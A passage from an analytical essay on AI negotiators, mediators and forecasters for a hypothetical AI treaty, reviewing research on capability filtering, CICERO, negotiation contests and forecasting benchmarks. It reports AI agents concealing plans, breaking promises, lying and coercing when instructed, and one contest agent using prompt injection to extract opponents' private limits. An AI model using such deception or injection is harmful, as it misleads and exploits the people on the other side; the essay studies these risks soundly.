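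General coding skill probably explains much of the remaining 81%, since an exploit is a piece of code and the same persistence with long, fiddly problems helps in both. But this result doesn't prove that a model that is good at programming must also be good at hacking. Moonshot made its cuts only in the later stages of training, on a model that could already solve a third of the tasks, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered everything from the start. Some security material may also have slipped through, and the test cannot separate these explanations.

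K3 shows that a capable model can have weak spots. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, or training on another model's outputs, may explain why K3 lagged so far behind at exploits. The US government has accused Moonshot of distilling one of Anthropic's models. If Moonshot did, K3 could have copied only the skills that those outputs contained.

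### Why strategy is harder to remove than facts

Virology is easy to filter out of training data. Most of what a weapon-maker would need to know about a particular virus appears in a limited number of papers, which use words that rarely appear elsewhere. A model trained without those papers cannot work out the results of laboratory experiments from unrelated text.

Strategic reasoning has no such vocabulary. A model can learn how people bluff, form alliances and exploit impatience, as well as what they believe and want, from a history of the Congress of Vienna, a detective novel, a report on a football transfer or an email thread about a meeting room. O'Brien and colleagues could tolerate losing 8% of their documents, but a filter for strategy and human motives might have to remove most of what people have ever written. Ziems and colleagues' results support this, since even small models learned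 to predict survey answers from general web text.

A model can learn a subject from traces of it in the training data. Rathi and Radford recount that GPT-2, a 2019 model, picked up basic French although its developers had trained it on English documents, because some of those documents quoted a little French. A filter that removed 95% of the scheming in literature would still leave far more scheming than there was French in GPT-2's training data.

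The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues could still use dangerous information when a prompt contained it, so they had lost the knowledge but not the ability to reason with it. If Ardia and Belmar used a mediator without knowledge of virology, it would also have to work without web search, or anyone could give it the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues found no defence that withstood further training combined with dangerous information in the prompt.

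None of these experiments tried to remove strategic reasoning or a model of humans. The closest study tested whether one social ability depends on another. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) compared people with OpenAI's 2025 model o3 at persuading someone to accept a proposal. In a tightly controlled version, where the persuader had to work out what the other party knew and wanted, people did better than o3. In two more realistic experiments, o3 persuaded people at least as well as human persuaders did, although it appealed less to their states of mind. In the hidden-information condition, it also disclosed more facts about the proposals than human persuaders did.

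At least one model can therefore persuade people without being good at reasoning about their minds. This is a difficulty for proposals such as Arbital's behaviorist genie, which is meant to be safer because it hardly models people. Such a system might still change people's minds if giving them a lot of relevant information is enough.

The objection's third premise is too strong for some dangerous abilities and about right for others. Developers can probably build a capable mediator that knows almost nothing about biological weapons, and they can make it somewhat worse at hacking. But they have no known way to build one that negotiates well and cannot plan strategically. Because a mediator needs strategic ability to do its job, the argument about that ability depends on how much the job requires.

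If an ability can be separated from the rest, developers may not have to choose between keeping it and removing it. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to confine a subject to a chosen part of a model's parameters during training and then delete that part. The method works even when some of the training text is mislabelled. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), this approach can produce two models from one training run, one with the dangerous ability for trusted users and one without it. Ardia and Belmar could give the first to their inspectors, who may need to recognise a hacked chip, and use the second in negotiations.

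## Negotiation support: how much strategy and mind-reading it needs

A capable mediator will have some strategic ability, so Ardia and Belmar need to know how much of it the work calls for. That depends on which part of the negotiation they hand over. Negotiation support includes at least four jobs:

- Summarising positions. The system reads what each side has written and finds wording that both would recognise as fair. It needs good language skills and a rough idea of what each author would object to.
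- Searching for package deals. The system looks for combinations of terms that leave both sides better off. It needs arithmetic, and scores that show how much each side cares about each term.
- Mediating. The system hears things that each side hides from the other, and proposes terms. It needs to estimate what each side would accept, and to cope with the fact that both may be lying.
- Representing one side. The system bargains for one government against another. It needs to plan, predict its opponent and decide what to reveal.

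### Wording that a group will accept

The Habermas Machine summarises positions and does a little mediating. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Each member of a small group, usually of five, writes a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model writes many possible group statements, and another uses each person's paragraph to predict how that person would rank them. The program treats the predicted rankings as votes and shows the group the winning statement. People then write criticisms, and the system produces a revised statement in the same way.

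Both language models were versions of Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model that the team trained further on participants' ratings and rankings. In 75 groups, a randomly chosen member acted as a human mediator and earned a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. This is a modest result, because the human mediators had some training but were not professionals.

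The groups also became less divided. In one set of groups, the share unanimously on one side of a question rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not rise in groups whose members only read each other's opinions, but it did seem to rise when a human mediator wrote the winning statement. This suggests that collecting people's views privately and offering them a shared text matters more than whether an AI does it.

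The adapted Chinchilla also did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model that worked from written instructions alone. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) call the Chinchilla version "relatively small and dated" and attribute its success to its training on people's actual preferences. Its model of people only predicts how the writer of a given paragraph would rank a few statements, and it makes no plans.

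Later work has mostly been about whether the machine looks for the right kind of agreement. The machine counts the predicted votes by the Schulze method, which *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) criticises because a slight majority can easily override a minority. In a group of five, a statement that three people slightly prefer will beat one that the other two would have accepted. Majority voting would not help Ardia and Belmar anyway, since either can refuse to sign. They would need a program that looks for text both prefer to having no treaty. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a deeper objection from Volpe, who points out that the philosopher Jürgen Habermas did not think deliberation should be designed to produce consensus.

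*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people, especially those sceptical of AI, were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it. Taking part also requires people to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, so *Habermolt* (2026) has AI representatives deliberate for them. This saves time, but the AI then has to represent people rather than just summarise what they say.

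Unlike the British participants, who had little reason to misstate their opinions about the voting age, Belmar's delegation has plenty of reasons to misstate its position on inspections. Nobody has shown that the Habermas Machine would work well with people who deliberately misstate their views.

### Trading one term for another

Searching for package deals can require even less understanding of people than summarising does. Suppose Ardia and Belmar each divide 10 points between two treaty terms according to how much it cares about each.

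| | Ardia's points for getting its way | Belmar's points for getting its way |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise inspections | 8 | 3 |
| Exemption for military data centres | 2 | 7 |

If Ardia and Belmar compromise halfway on both terms, each gets 5 points. If Ardia gets its inspections and Belmar gets its exemption, Ardia gets 8 and Belmar gets 7. Negotiators call this kind of trade log-rolling. With 20 terms and four versions of each, there are about 1.1 trillion possible packages, but ordinary optimisation software can search them without information about who Belmar's president is or what she fears.

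The difficulty is getting honest scores. If Belmar greatly exaggerates how much it cares about inspections, the software will offer it something extra for accepting them.

### A small system that played Diplomacy

The best-known AI system to negotiate for one side against people is CICERO, which Meta built to play Diplomacy. In this board game, seven players control European powers before the First World War. They exchange private messages, make non-binding promises, and then all move at once. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes CICERO as a language model connected to a separate planning engine. The language model has 2.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by present standards, and Meta trained it on messages from about 40,000 human games.

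The planning engine predicts what each player will do from two things: how people usually play after a similar conversation, and how much each move would benefit that player. In simplified form, the probability of a move *a* is proportional to

τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

Here τ(a) is the probability that a typical human would choose the move, Q(a) is its estimated value to the player, and λ controls how closely the prediction follows human habit. Suppose that Austria has promised to support CICERO, that 80% of people would keep such a promise, and that breaking it would be worth 0.2 more to Austria. If λ is 1, the predicted probability of betrayal is 23%. If λ is 0.1, self-interest counts for much more, and the probability rises to 65%.

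CICERO then chooses its own best move and passes the plan to the language model, which writes messages consistent with that plan. In 40 online games against 82 people, it averaged a score of 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. It finished in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. The players did not know that one of them was an AI.

CICERO is good evidence that a system can combine strategic planning with a useful model of people while having almost no general capability. But the game Diplomacy made this much easier than negotiating a treaty would, because it has a fixed map, a list of legal moves and a score, and Meta had records of over 125,000 games. Treaty talks between Ardia and Belmar have none of these.

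### Did CICERO deceive anyone?

Bakhtin and colleagues say they controlled CICERO's messages so that it was "largely honest and helpful" to the players it spoke to. To teach the language model to match words to moves, they labelled each message from human games with the moves it implied, using a separate model trained only on conversations in which the players seemed truthful. During play, CICERO based its messages about the current turn on the move it planned to make.

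This design still left room for concealment. A filter removed messages that would lower CICERO's expected score, such as one warning a neighbour of an attack. CICERO also revised its plan whenever it sent or received a message, so it could make a promise that matched its plan and later change the plan without telling the other player. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* cites CICERO as an example of an AI learning to hide information strategically. It adds that such behaviour can arise without an explicit model of the opponent, but CICERO's engine does model its opponents by predicting every other player's moves.

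Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 24 new games in which people knew that some of the players were CICERO. They used software to detect messages that promised a particular move the sender then didn't make. Such messages made up 0.76% of what CICERO sent to people and 1.5% of what people sent to each other. But people suspected that 14.4% of CICERO's messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. CICERO was also less persuasive, succeeding 10.9% of the time when it suggested a move that a person had not planned, compared with 21.1% for human players.

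These figures support the claim that CICERO seldom broke explicit promises, although only about half of the broken promises the software flagged were real. The software also missed vaguer deceptions, such as agreeing to an alliance without meaning it, and could not detect silence about a planned attack. Most of the dispute is therefore about what counts as deception. Withholding a plan is normal in diplomacy but would be a serious fault in a mediator.

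CICERO won 20 of the 24 games, but it filled 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 if all players had been equally good. Its remaining advantage came mostly from planning. When Wongkamjan and colleagues had copies of CICERO play each other, the best form of communication gained a player only 0.2 more supply centres (the game's points) than random messages did, compared with a gain of 2.8 from playing as France instead of Russia.

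Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, built Diplomacy agents that could agree on contracts about joint plans. These agents beat agents that couldn't make contracts, but were vulnerable to agents that broke them. When the contract-making agents tended to punish contract-breakers, the advantage of breaking a contract shrank greatly. An honest AI delegate for Ardia would need a similar tendency to punish broken promises, because an opponent could exploit a delegate that always trusted its promises.

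### Two contests between negotiators

Since CICERO, researchers have mostly used general language models as negotiators and given them instructions in plain English. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran a competition in which 253 people wrote such instructions. The agents held about 120,000 negotiations with each other over a tenancy, a job offer and the price of a chair. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, so the competition compared instructions and could not show whether a more capable model negotiates better.

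Agents instructed to be warm reached more deals and earned more points overall when there were several issues to trade, but got less out of each deal. Dominant agents got more out of each deal but created less value for the two sides together. Before speaking, the agent with the best overall results worked out its priorities, its walk-away point and what the other side probably wanted, and it had protection against leaking these notes. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for the value it claimed.

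The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection, hiding commands in ordinary messages. It got its opponents to reveal their bargaining positions, then pressed for terms at least as good as those they revealed. The other agents rated it among the worst to deal with. If Ardia sent a poorly protected AI delegate to the treaty talks, Belmar might learn Ardia's private limits without understanding anything about its politics.

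The second contest, in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026), had nine negotiation programs bargain over simulated freight prices. Each program acted both for shippers and for the carriers who transport their goods. Some followed fixed rules, others searched or optimised, and others learned from examples or by trial and error. A matching procedure then paired shippers with carriers, so a program could agree on a price and still lose the customer to a cheaper rival.

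No program was best in every role and market. Among carriers in a balanced market, four programs tied for first, and the simplest rule-based one came last. Among shippers, the same rule-based program had the second-highest average profit, and only one program was significantly worse than the rest. A program trained by trial and error in isolated negotiations did well until shippers became scarce. It then won a customer in 16% of rounds, down from 62%, because it had never learned that a rival could undercut it.

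The researchers also tested nine language models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. The language models lost 32 of 36 comparisons against the two strongest programs and won none; the other four were inconclusive. One of these programs was an optimiser that estimates the highest or lowest price its opponent will accept. The other was a set of small decision trees trained to copy the optimiser.

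So neither the more sophisticated nor the more generally capable programs reliably won, at least when price was the only issue. But none of the language models was close to the best of late 2026, and one of the largest lost almost every customer because the researchers' computer ran it too slowly to answer in time. Another, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, had the highest average profit of any shipper, although its lead was not statistically significant. The contest is good evidence that a specialised program can negotiate a price, but it provides little evidence about disputes in which the parties have not yet agreed on what they are negotiating about.

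### Persuading, deceiving and threatening

Results such as deals reached or points earned do not show how an agent got them. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures separately how well one AI agent can persuade, deceive and coerce another. It defines persuasion as changing the other agent's mind without lies or threats.

In one of their tests, two agents arranged a meeting for their users. The first agent got its user's favourite time in 2.7% of runs when it was told to negotiate fairly. The researchers then told it to use one kind of influence.

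| Instruction to the first agent | Favourite time | No meeting arranged |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 36.3% | 34.9% |
| Deceive | 69.7% | 13.4% |
| Coerce | 53.5% | 44.7% |

The agents that persuaded or threatened often held out for the favourite time, so many of these negotiations failed. Lying was much more effective because the other agent usually gave way. The conversations with threats also had a shorter time limit, which probably raised their failure rate somewhat.

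It was hard to get agents to use one kind of influence without another. In separate tests, one agent needed another's approval. When an agent was told to persuade without making things up, more than half of the conversations still contained a false claim. Anthropic's Claude models almost never made threats, while some other models made them in nearly every conversation. This difference may come from training, which would mean developers can change how a negotiator behaves without making it worse at strategy.

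Researchers told the agents to do all of this, so the results show that the agents can do it and will when instructed, but not that an AI delegate would lie on its own initiative. Still, if Belmar's government told its delegate to get the best terms by any means, the delegate might lie wherever Ardia couldn't check the facts. Ardia would struggle to check an agent's calendar, but could much more easily check the number of chips in a declared data centre, at least once inspections begin.

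### How much a mediator can achieve without reading minds

A neutral mediator does not need to deceive anyone, but it still has to deal with parties that hide what they want. In 1983, the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when only each side knows what a deal is worth to it, in general no voluntary bargaining rules can produce every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy. This is the best-known of the impossibility theorems behind Forethought's warning about mediators.

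Suppose Belmar wants an exemption for one data centre and would offer Ardia trade concessions in return. The exemption is worth *v* to Belmar and would mean a loss of *c* for Ardia. Each number is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and each government knows only its own. A deal is worthwhile whenever *v* is greater than *c*. If all worthwhile deals happened, the average gain would be 1/6.

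The parties will tell the truth only if lying wouldn't earn them more. Belmar could claim to value the exemption slightly less than it does, so its expected profit must rise with *v* at a rate equal to its chance of getting a deal. If every worthwhile deal happens, that chance is *v*, and Belmar's profit has to be at least v²/2, which averages 1/6. Ardia's profit must also average at least 1/6, so together they need at least 1/3, but the deals produce only 1/6 on average.

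The mediator can close this gap by refusing deals with small gains. If it requires *v* to exceed *c* by at least *k*, the two sides need a combined average profit of (1 − k)³/3, and the deals produce an average gain of (1 − k)²(1 + 2k)/6. The two amounts are equal when k = 1/4. The average gain is then 9/64, which is 27/32, or about 84%, of the possible 1/6.

A mediator can reach this limit with simple published rules. Each government submits a sealed price, and if Belmar's bid is at least as high as Ardia's asking price, they trade at the midpoint. In one equilibrium, where neither side can do better by bidding differently, Belmar bids 2*v*/3 + 1/12 and Ardia asks for 2*c*/3 + 1/4. If *v* is 0.8 and *c* is 0.4, Belmar bids about 0.62 and Ardia asks for about 0.52, so they trade. If *c* is 0.6 instead, Ardia asks for 0.65 and the talks fail, although a deal would have produced a combined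 gain of 0.2.

The mediator must not reopen the talks after such a failure, because both sides would then have a reason to hold out in the first round. A program that compares two numbers and keeps to its rules can do this job without a model of humans.

But the missing 16% of the gain comes from 44% of the worthwhile deals, the ones that benefit the two sides only slightly. A treaty that both cabinets barely prefer to racing would be among them.

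A mediator can do better only if it knows more about what the parties hide. Suppose it could reliably tell whether each value was in the upper or lower half of the range. If Belmar's was in the upper half and Ardia's in the lower, it could propose a price of 1/2, which both would accept. It would need the sealed bids only when both values were in the same half. The share of the gain lost would fall from 16% to 4%, and to 1% if the mediator could place each value in the correct quarter. It would have to infer this from evidence such as budgets, past agreements and domestic politics, because the parties would again have a reason to lie if it asked them.

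A rough human model is therefore enough to get most of the improvement, at least in this simple case. The same knowledge has a different effect if only one side has it. Suppose Ardia would lose nothing from the exemption, and its delegate makes a single offer that Belmar can accept or refuse.

| What Ardia knows about Belmar's value | Ardia's average gain | Belmar's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Only that it is between 0 and 1 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
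| Which half it is in | 0.313 | 0.156 |
| Which quarter it is in | 0.391 | 0.102 |
| The exact value | 0.500 | 0 |

Both sides gain when Ardia knows which half of the range Belmar's value is in, because Ardia stops asking for prices that Belmar would refuse. More precise knowledge helps Ardia at Belmar's expense. The two could agree to use a mediator that makes only rough estimates, but neither could stop the other from giving its own delegate a much better model of its opponent.

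## Strategic forecasting: what accuracy requires and when a forecaster becomes a planner

A forecasting system could supply much of that model of an opponent. Before the next round of talks, Ardia's cabinet wants to know how likely Belmar is to sign, how many chips Belmar will own in two years, and whether Belmar would leave the treaty after a dispute. Researchers have better evidence about how well AI answers such questions than about how well it negotiates, because events eventually show which forecasts were right.

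### How accurate AI forecasters are

The usual measure of a forecaster's accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability the forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If Ardia's forecaster gives an 80% chance that Belmar will sign, the forecast scores 0.04 if Belmar signs and 0.64 if Belmar refuses. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is 80% but reports *p* can expect a score of (p − 0.8)² + 0.16, which is lowest when *p* is 0.8.

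The best-known comparison of AI and human forecasting uses superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. Half of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and half from statistical series such as share prices. Cassi's system also ranked above the median superforecaster on the market questions, which no AI had done before.

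The human forecasts in this comparison date from July 2024. The superforecasters answered only once, and the institute extrapolates from those answers. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters worked largely alone with little chance to update, although teams that discuss and update do better. The institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

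A more awkward criticism is that entrants can do fairly well on the market questions by copying the market's price, which they see as it stood ten days before their forecasts are due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market, and that none did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests. The comparison is slightly harsh because it uses the price on the due date, which is more accurate than the one entrants saw. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to demonstrably beating the market, and both do so if each is tested alone. Dominus considers this fair because other people had singled them out beforehand.

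Weaker systems forecast much better when they can see the market price. On an index where always answering 50% earns 50 points, the benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. These models also had no access to news, so a well-equipped forecaster's score would drop less without the price. But Ardia's forecaster would have to work without one, since no public market can price an offer that Ardia has not yet revealed.

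Metaculus, a forecasting platform, provides a more recent human baseline by comparing a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots each season. The score on each question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability. The bots trailed by 20.03 points per question in spring 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) puts the latest gap at 0.26 points. If the professionals gave the actual outcome a 60% probability, the bots would have given it 49% at a gap of 20 points and 59.8% at a gap of 0.26.

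The summer difference is well within the range of chance, though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. De Neufville (2026), who works with one of the competing AI firms, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup in August 2026. The cup is open to both people and AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that a few leading human superforecasters no longer felt confident of beating the bots.

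These results are strong enough to say that AI now forecasts public events about as well as excellent human forecasters. Most of the questions resolve within months and concern matters that newspapers cover. A secret decision by Belmar's cabinet is harder to forecast, and none of these contests tests that kind of forecast.

### What makes a forecaster accurate

Forecasting tests "information retrieval, world modeling, judgment under uncertainty", according to Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026). If accuracy required the most capable model available, a government could not have a good forecaster without also having all that model's other capabilities. The evidence suggests that general capability helps, but that specialised training and scaffolding (the software around a model) can replace some of it.

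*AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) combined 11 Metaculus analyses. In the early tournaments, the choice of model mattered most, and a frontier model with one simple prompt could finish in the top five. By autumn 2025 nearly everyone used a frontier model, and differences in scaffolding, such as running several searches and averaging several forecasts, began to decide the ranking. The best five bots with scaffolding beat a plain bot on the same model by 5 to 11 points per question. New models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so Metaculus estimates that good scaffolding is worth around nine months of model progress.

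It is less clear which parts of the scaffolding help. Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best* compared 33 features of the bots with their scores in spring 2026 and found no significant links after correcting for the number of features tested. The strongest correlation, 0.42, was between score and using GPT-5.4 for the final answer. In a cleaner test of eight models, Metaculus found that every model did better at higher reasoning effort than at standard effort.

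*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) found much less benefit from better models. Six models answered 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with no search and no information beyond the question. On events after the models' training data ended, always forecasting the average frequency of "yes" gave a Brier score of 0.216. Four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, and the newer versions were no better than the older ones. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly worse than Opus 4.1. Size helped only the much weaker Qwen models, which scored 0.234 with 7 billion parameters and 0.210 with 32 billion.

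The two findings are compatible. Without news, a model cannot know that Belmar's defence minister resigned last week, and more reasoning cannot make up for that. Li and colleagues acknowledge that internet access could change how the models compare. In one live test that Metaculus cites, removing search made a forecaster's Brier score 3.6 times worse. Ardia's forecaster would therefore depend heavily on what it could read, including any intelligence reports the government let it see.

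### Small forecasters that learn from the news

A developer can also train a model specifically to forecast. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes one such model, OpenForecaster-8B, which has only 8 billion parameters. One AI system turned about 248,000 news articles, none later than April 2025, into questions such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister. Another removed questions that were unclear or gave away the answer, leaving about 52,000.

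The team then trained the model by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. The model had to give an answer and a probability *q* that it was right. Part of the reward was an adapted Brier score, equal to 1 − (1 − q)² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one. Trained on this score alone, the model learned to avoid hard questions, answering "Unknown" to about 40% of all questions. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns an expected 0.01, barely more than the 0 earned by answering "Unknown" with no confidence. When Chandak and colleagues added a point for each correct answer, the expected reward for the same guess rose to 0.11, and the model answered "Unknown" to only about 4% of questions.

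The final test had 302 questions about events from May to August 2025. The model could read five short extracts from news published at least a month before each outcome. It had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, which is 15 times its size. It also named the right answer more often than Qwen3-235B, which is about 30 times its size, although some other large models were slightly more accurate. On a separate set of 86 questions, it was the most accurate model compared. On Metaculus questions, it did worse than a few larger models.

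OpenForecaster received its news extracts ready-made. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) trains GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, to find its own evidence as well as to forecast. The model forecast 1,028 Polymarket events on several dates before each outcome. On each date it could run calculations, and it could search and read only the news published by then.

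The test's questions could have several possible answers, and the Brier score sums the squared errors across all of them, so scores are higher than for yes-or-no questions. Spreading the probability evenly scored 0.771. The untrained model scored 0.731 and the trained one 0.626, nearly the same as the 0.624 that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored at high effort with the same tools. Training on several dates for each event helped most with forecasts made more than two weeks ahead.

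To find out where the gain came from, Ye and colleagues gave different models the same sets of articles and didn't let them search. Articles found by the trained model improved every model's score by 0.011 to 0.016. When both read the same articles, the trained model beat the untrained one by about 0.06. So roughly four-fifths of the improvement came from judging the evidence better, and the rest from finding better evidence.

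Ye and colleagues also applied OpenForecaster's training recipe to the same starting model. The trained model scored 0.765 on the main test, worse than the untrained model, but it improved on a second test. It had learned from ready-made extracts and made only 8.3 tool calls per forecast, compared with 12.4 for the untrained model. OpenForecaster's success therefore looks more dependent on someone else supplying good articles.

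Specialised training therefore makes a modest model much better at forecasting, but the strongest general models still have an advantage. Metaculus concluded in May 2026 that small specialised forecasters could approach the previous generation of closed models, but that none had matched the best models of their own time. Even AlphaBet gave the actual outcome, on average, only about two-thirds of the probability that the market crowd gave it. A cautious government might still accept weaker forecasts. It could use an older model with good scaffolding and forecast about as well as a newer model without any, though a rival that used the newer model with good scaffolding would forecast better.

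### When better models give worse ranges

More capable models make worse forecasts on some questions that matter to a treaty. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, first noticed this in a strategy game. They had AI players build rival empires, stopped each game at some point, and gave language models a written report of the situation. The models then forecast quantities such as an empire's treasury or population at later dates. They answered some questions with a single probability and others with five percentile estimates, from the 10th to the 90th.

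Merrill and colleagues compared the accuracy of 28 models with their ranking on Epoch AI's general capability index. A rank correlation of +1 would mean that more capable models were always more accurate. For forecasts given as ranges, the correlation was +0.67 at the shortest horizon and −0.42 at the longest, where more capable models tended to be less accurate. For yes-or-no questions about the same games, it was +0.45.

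The cause was that more capable models detected growth sooner and extended it further, so their 90th percentile rose with the trend while their 10th percentile hardly moved. When a war or a collapse then ended the growth, the 90th percentile was far too high.

A yes-or-no score can miss this completely. Suppose two systems forecast how many AI chips Belmar will own in two years, and both give a 90% chance of more than 100,000. One puts its 90th percentile at 300,000 and the other at 3 million. Belmar ends up with 120,000, so both get an excellent Brier score of 0.01. But a standard penalty for a 90th percentile above the outcome is a tenth of the difference, which is 18,000 for the first system and 288,000 for the second. Merrill and colleagues scored the ranges with a measure that in effect adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold, so it penalizes such errors.

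To check the explanation, they generated 50 artificial epidemics in which cases grew exponentially until an intervention cut transmission. The correlation with capability was −0.62. When growth was linear before the same kind of break, the correlation was +0.61, so a sudden break alone does not cause the problem. They also compared two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, each before and after post-training. Larger size and post-training both made the errors worse. Post-training made the error at least ten times larger on 41% of the epidemics for the smaller model and 63% for the larger.

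The pattern also appeared in real data:

| Series | Correlation with capability at long horizons |
|---|---|
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 American cities from 2006 | −0.67 |
| Prices in 12 episodes of hyperinflation | −0.59 |
| Measles in American states, 1928 to 1962 | −0.42 |

Merrill and colleagues chose the first three because they already knew the growth had ended. The measles data are better evidence because they include every usable season from before the vaccine, a total of 1,339 series. More capable models did better at forecasting two weeks ahead, with a correlation of +0.64. There was no reversal for influenza, which grows less explosively.

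Ignorance is only a small part of the explanation. Telling the models that they were looking at COVID-19 cases in a named country made the more capable ones better again. But naming the subject made no difference for hyperinflation, even though the models identified the crisis 46 times out of 48 when asked directly. When forecasting Brazilian prices for the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might stabilise them but followed the trend anyway, and its central estimate was about seven million times too high.

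The study has limits. The correlation for the strategy game could plausibly be anywhere between −0.72 and −0.02, and the newest model tested dates from early 2026. In the experiments on epidemics and real data, the models that can reason at length used only minimal effort. More effort may not remove the reversal, however, because in the strategy game the models that did reason showed a stronger one, with a correlation of −0.56.

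If the treaty works, Belmar's chip stock will probably grow rapidly and then stop growing when the limits take effect. A forecaster that extends the earlier trend could convince Ardia's cabinet that Belmar might soon have millions of chips, which is a reason to race instead of signing. Ardia should therefore ask for ranges as well as probabilities and check them against a simple statistical model. It also shouldn't rely on the parity result for these forecasts, since that benchmark had only yes-or-no questions. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to add questions about ranges in autumn 2026.

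### From forecaster to planner

Most of the questions in these tests are about what will happen, but Ardia's cabinet needs to know what would happen if it made a particular offer. Suppose the cabinet asks its forecaster about four possible moves and gets these hypothetical answers.

| Ardia's move | Chance that Belmar signs | Chance that Belmar complies for two years, if it signs | Chance of both |
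|---|---|---|---|
| Offer trade concessions | 40% | 80% | 32% |
| Open both countries' military data centres to inspectors | 55% | 85% | 47% |
| Threaten to cut off chip supplies | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| Spread a false report that Ardia is a year ahead in AI | 75% | 70% | 53% |

Each answer is only a forecast. But if a short program picks the highest number in the last column, the combined system has chosen a strategy, in this case lying. The forecasts provide the strategic skill, but the forecaster has no goals. The goal comes from the instruction to pick the highest number. CICERO, the Diplomacy program, worked in much the same way when it predicted the other players' moves and then chose its best reply.

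Planning several rounds ahead requires only more forecasts. If Ardia has 20 possible moves in each round and Belmar has three likely replies to each, planning three rounds takes about 73,000 forecasts. According to Metaculus, the makers of the best bots spent about $1.40 per question in autumn 2025. At that price, the plan would cost Ardia about $100,000, which is trivial for a state. A predictor designed to have no aims, such as Bengio's Scientist AI, could answer the same questions.

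Planning does need better forecasts than the contests measure, for three reasons. One is that most conditional forecasts can never be checked. Ardia will make only one of the four moves, so nobody will find out whether the forecasts for the other three were right. Training on outcomes, as OpenForecaster and AlphaBet do, therefore gives little direct feedback about moves that nobody made.

Another is that the historical record can mislead. Suppose a forecaster learns from 100 past disputes, half of them bitter and half mild.

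| Type of dispute | Agreements after a threat | Agreements without a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Bitter | 12 of 40 | 2 of 10 |
| Mild | 9 of 10 | 32 of 40 |
| All | 21 of 50 | 34 of 50 |

Whether relations are good or bad, disputes with a threat end in agreement 10 percentage points more often than disputes without one. Across the whole record, however, 42% of disputes with a threat end in agreement, compared with 68% of those without, because governments mostly threaten when relations are already bad. A forecaster using only the overall rates would advise Ardia never to threaten. To give good advice, it has to account for why governments acted as they did, which takes a better world model than predicting the outcome of a dispute already under way.

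The last reason is that searching through many options favours those the forecaster overrates. Suppose Ardia's program tests 1,000 packages that each have a true 40% chance of success, and the forecasts are typically 5 points too high or too low. The package with the highest forecast will appear to have about a 56% chance. Testing more options makes it more likely that the top forecast is an error. A forecaster can be good enough to warn a cabinet about cheating and still be unreliable for choosing among a thousand unusual offers, which supports the view that AI becomes useful at this task before it becomes dangerous.

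Ardia has some control over how far its forecaster becomes a planner. If officials write a short list of honest offers and ask only about those, they are using forecasts much as diplomats already use advice from embassies. In the invented example, excluding the threat and the false report leaves joint inspections as the best choice and lowers the chance of success by about 6 percentage points. An automatic filter would catch a lie more easily than a campaign of true but carefully selected stories. A limit on the number of questions would help more, because it would keep the program from searching thousands of messages for the one that Belmar's ministers are least able to resist. Both restrictions are in the software around the forecaster, so a government in a hurry could remove them in an afternoon.

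### Forecasts that change what they predict

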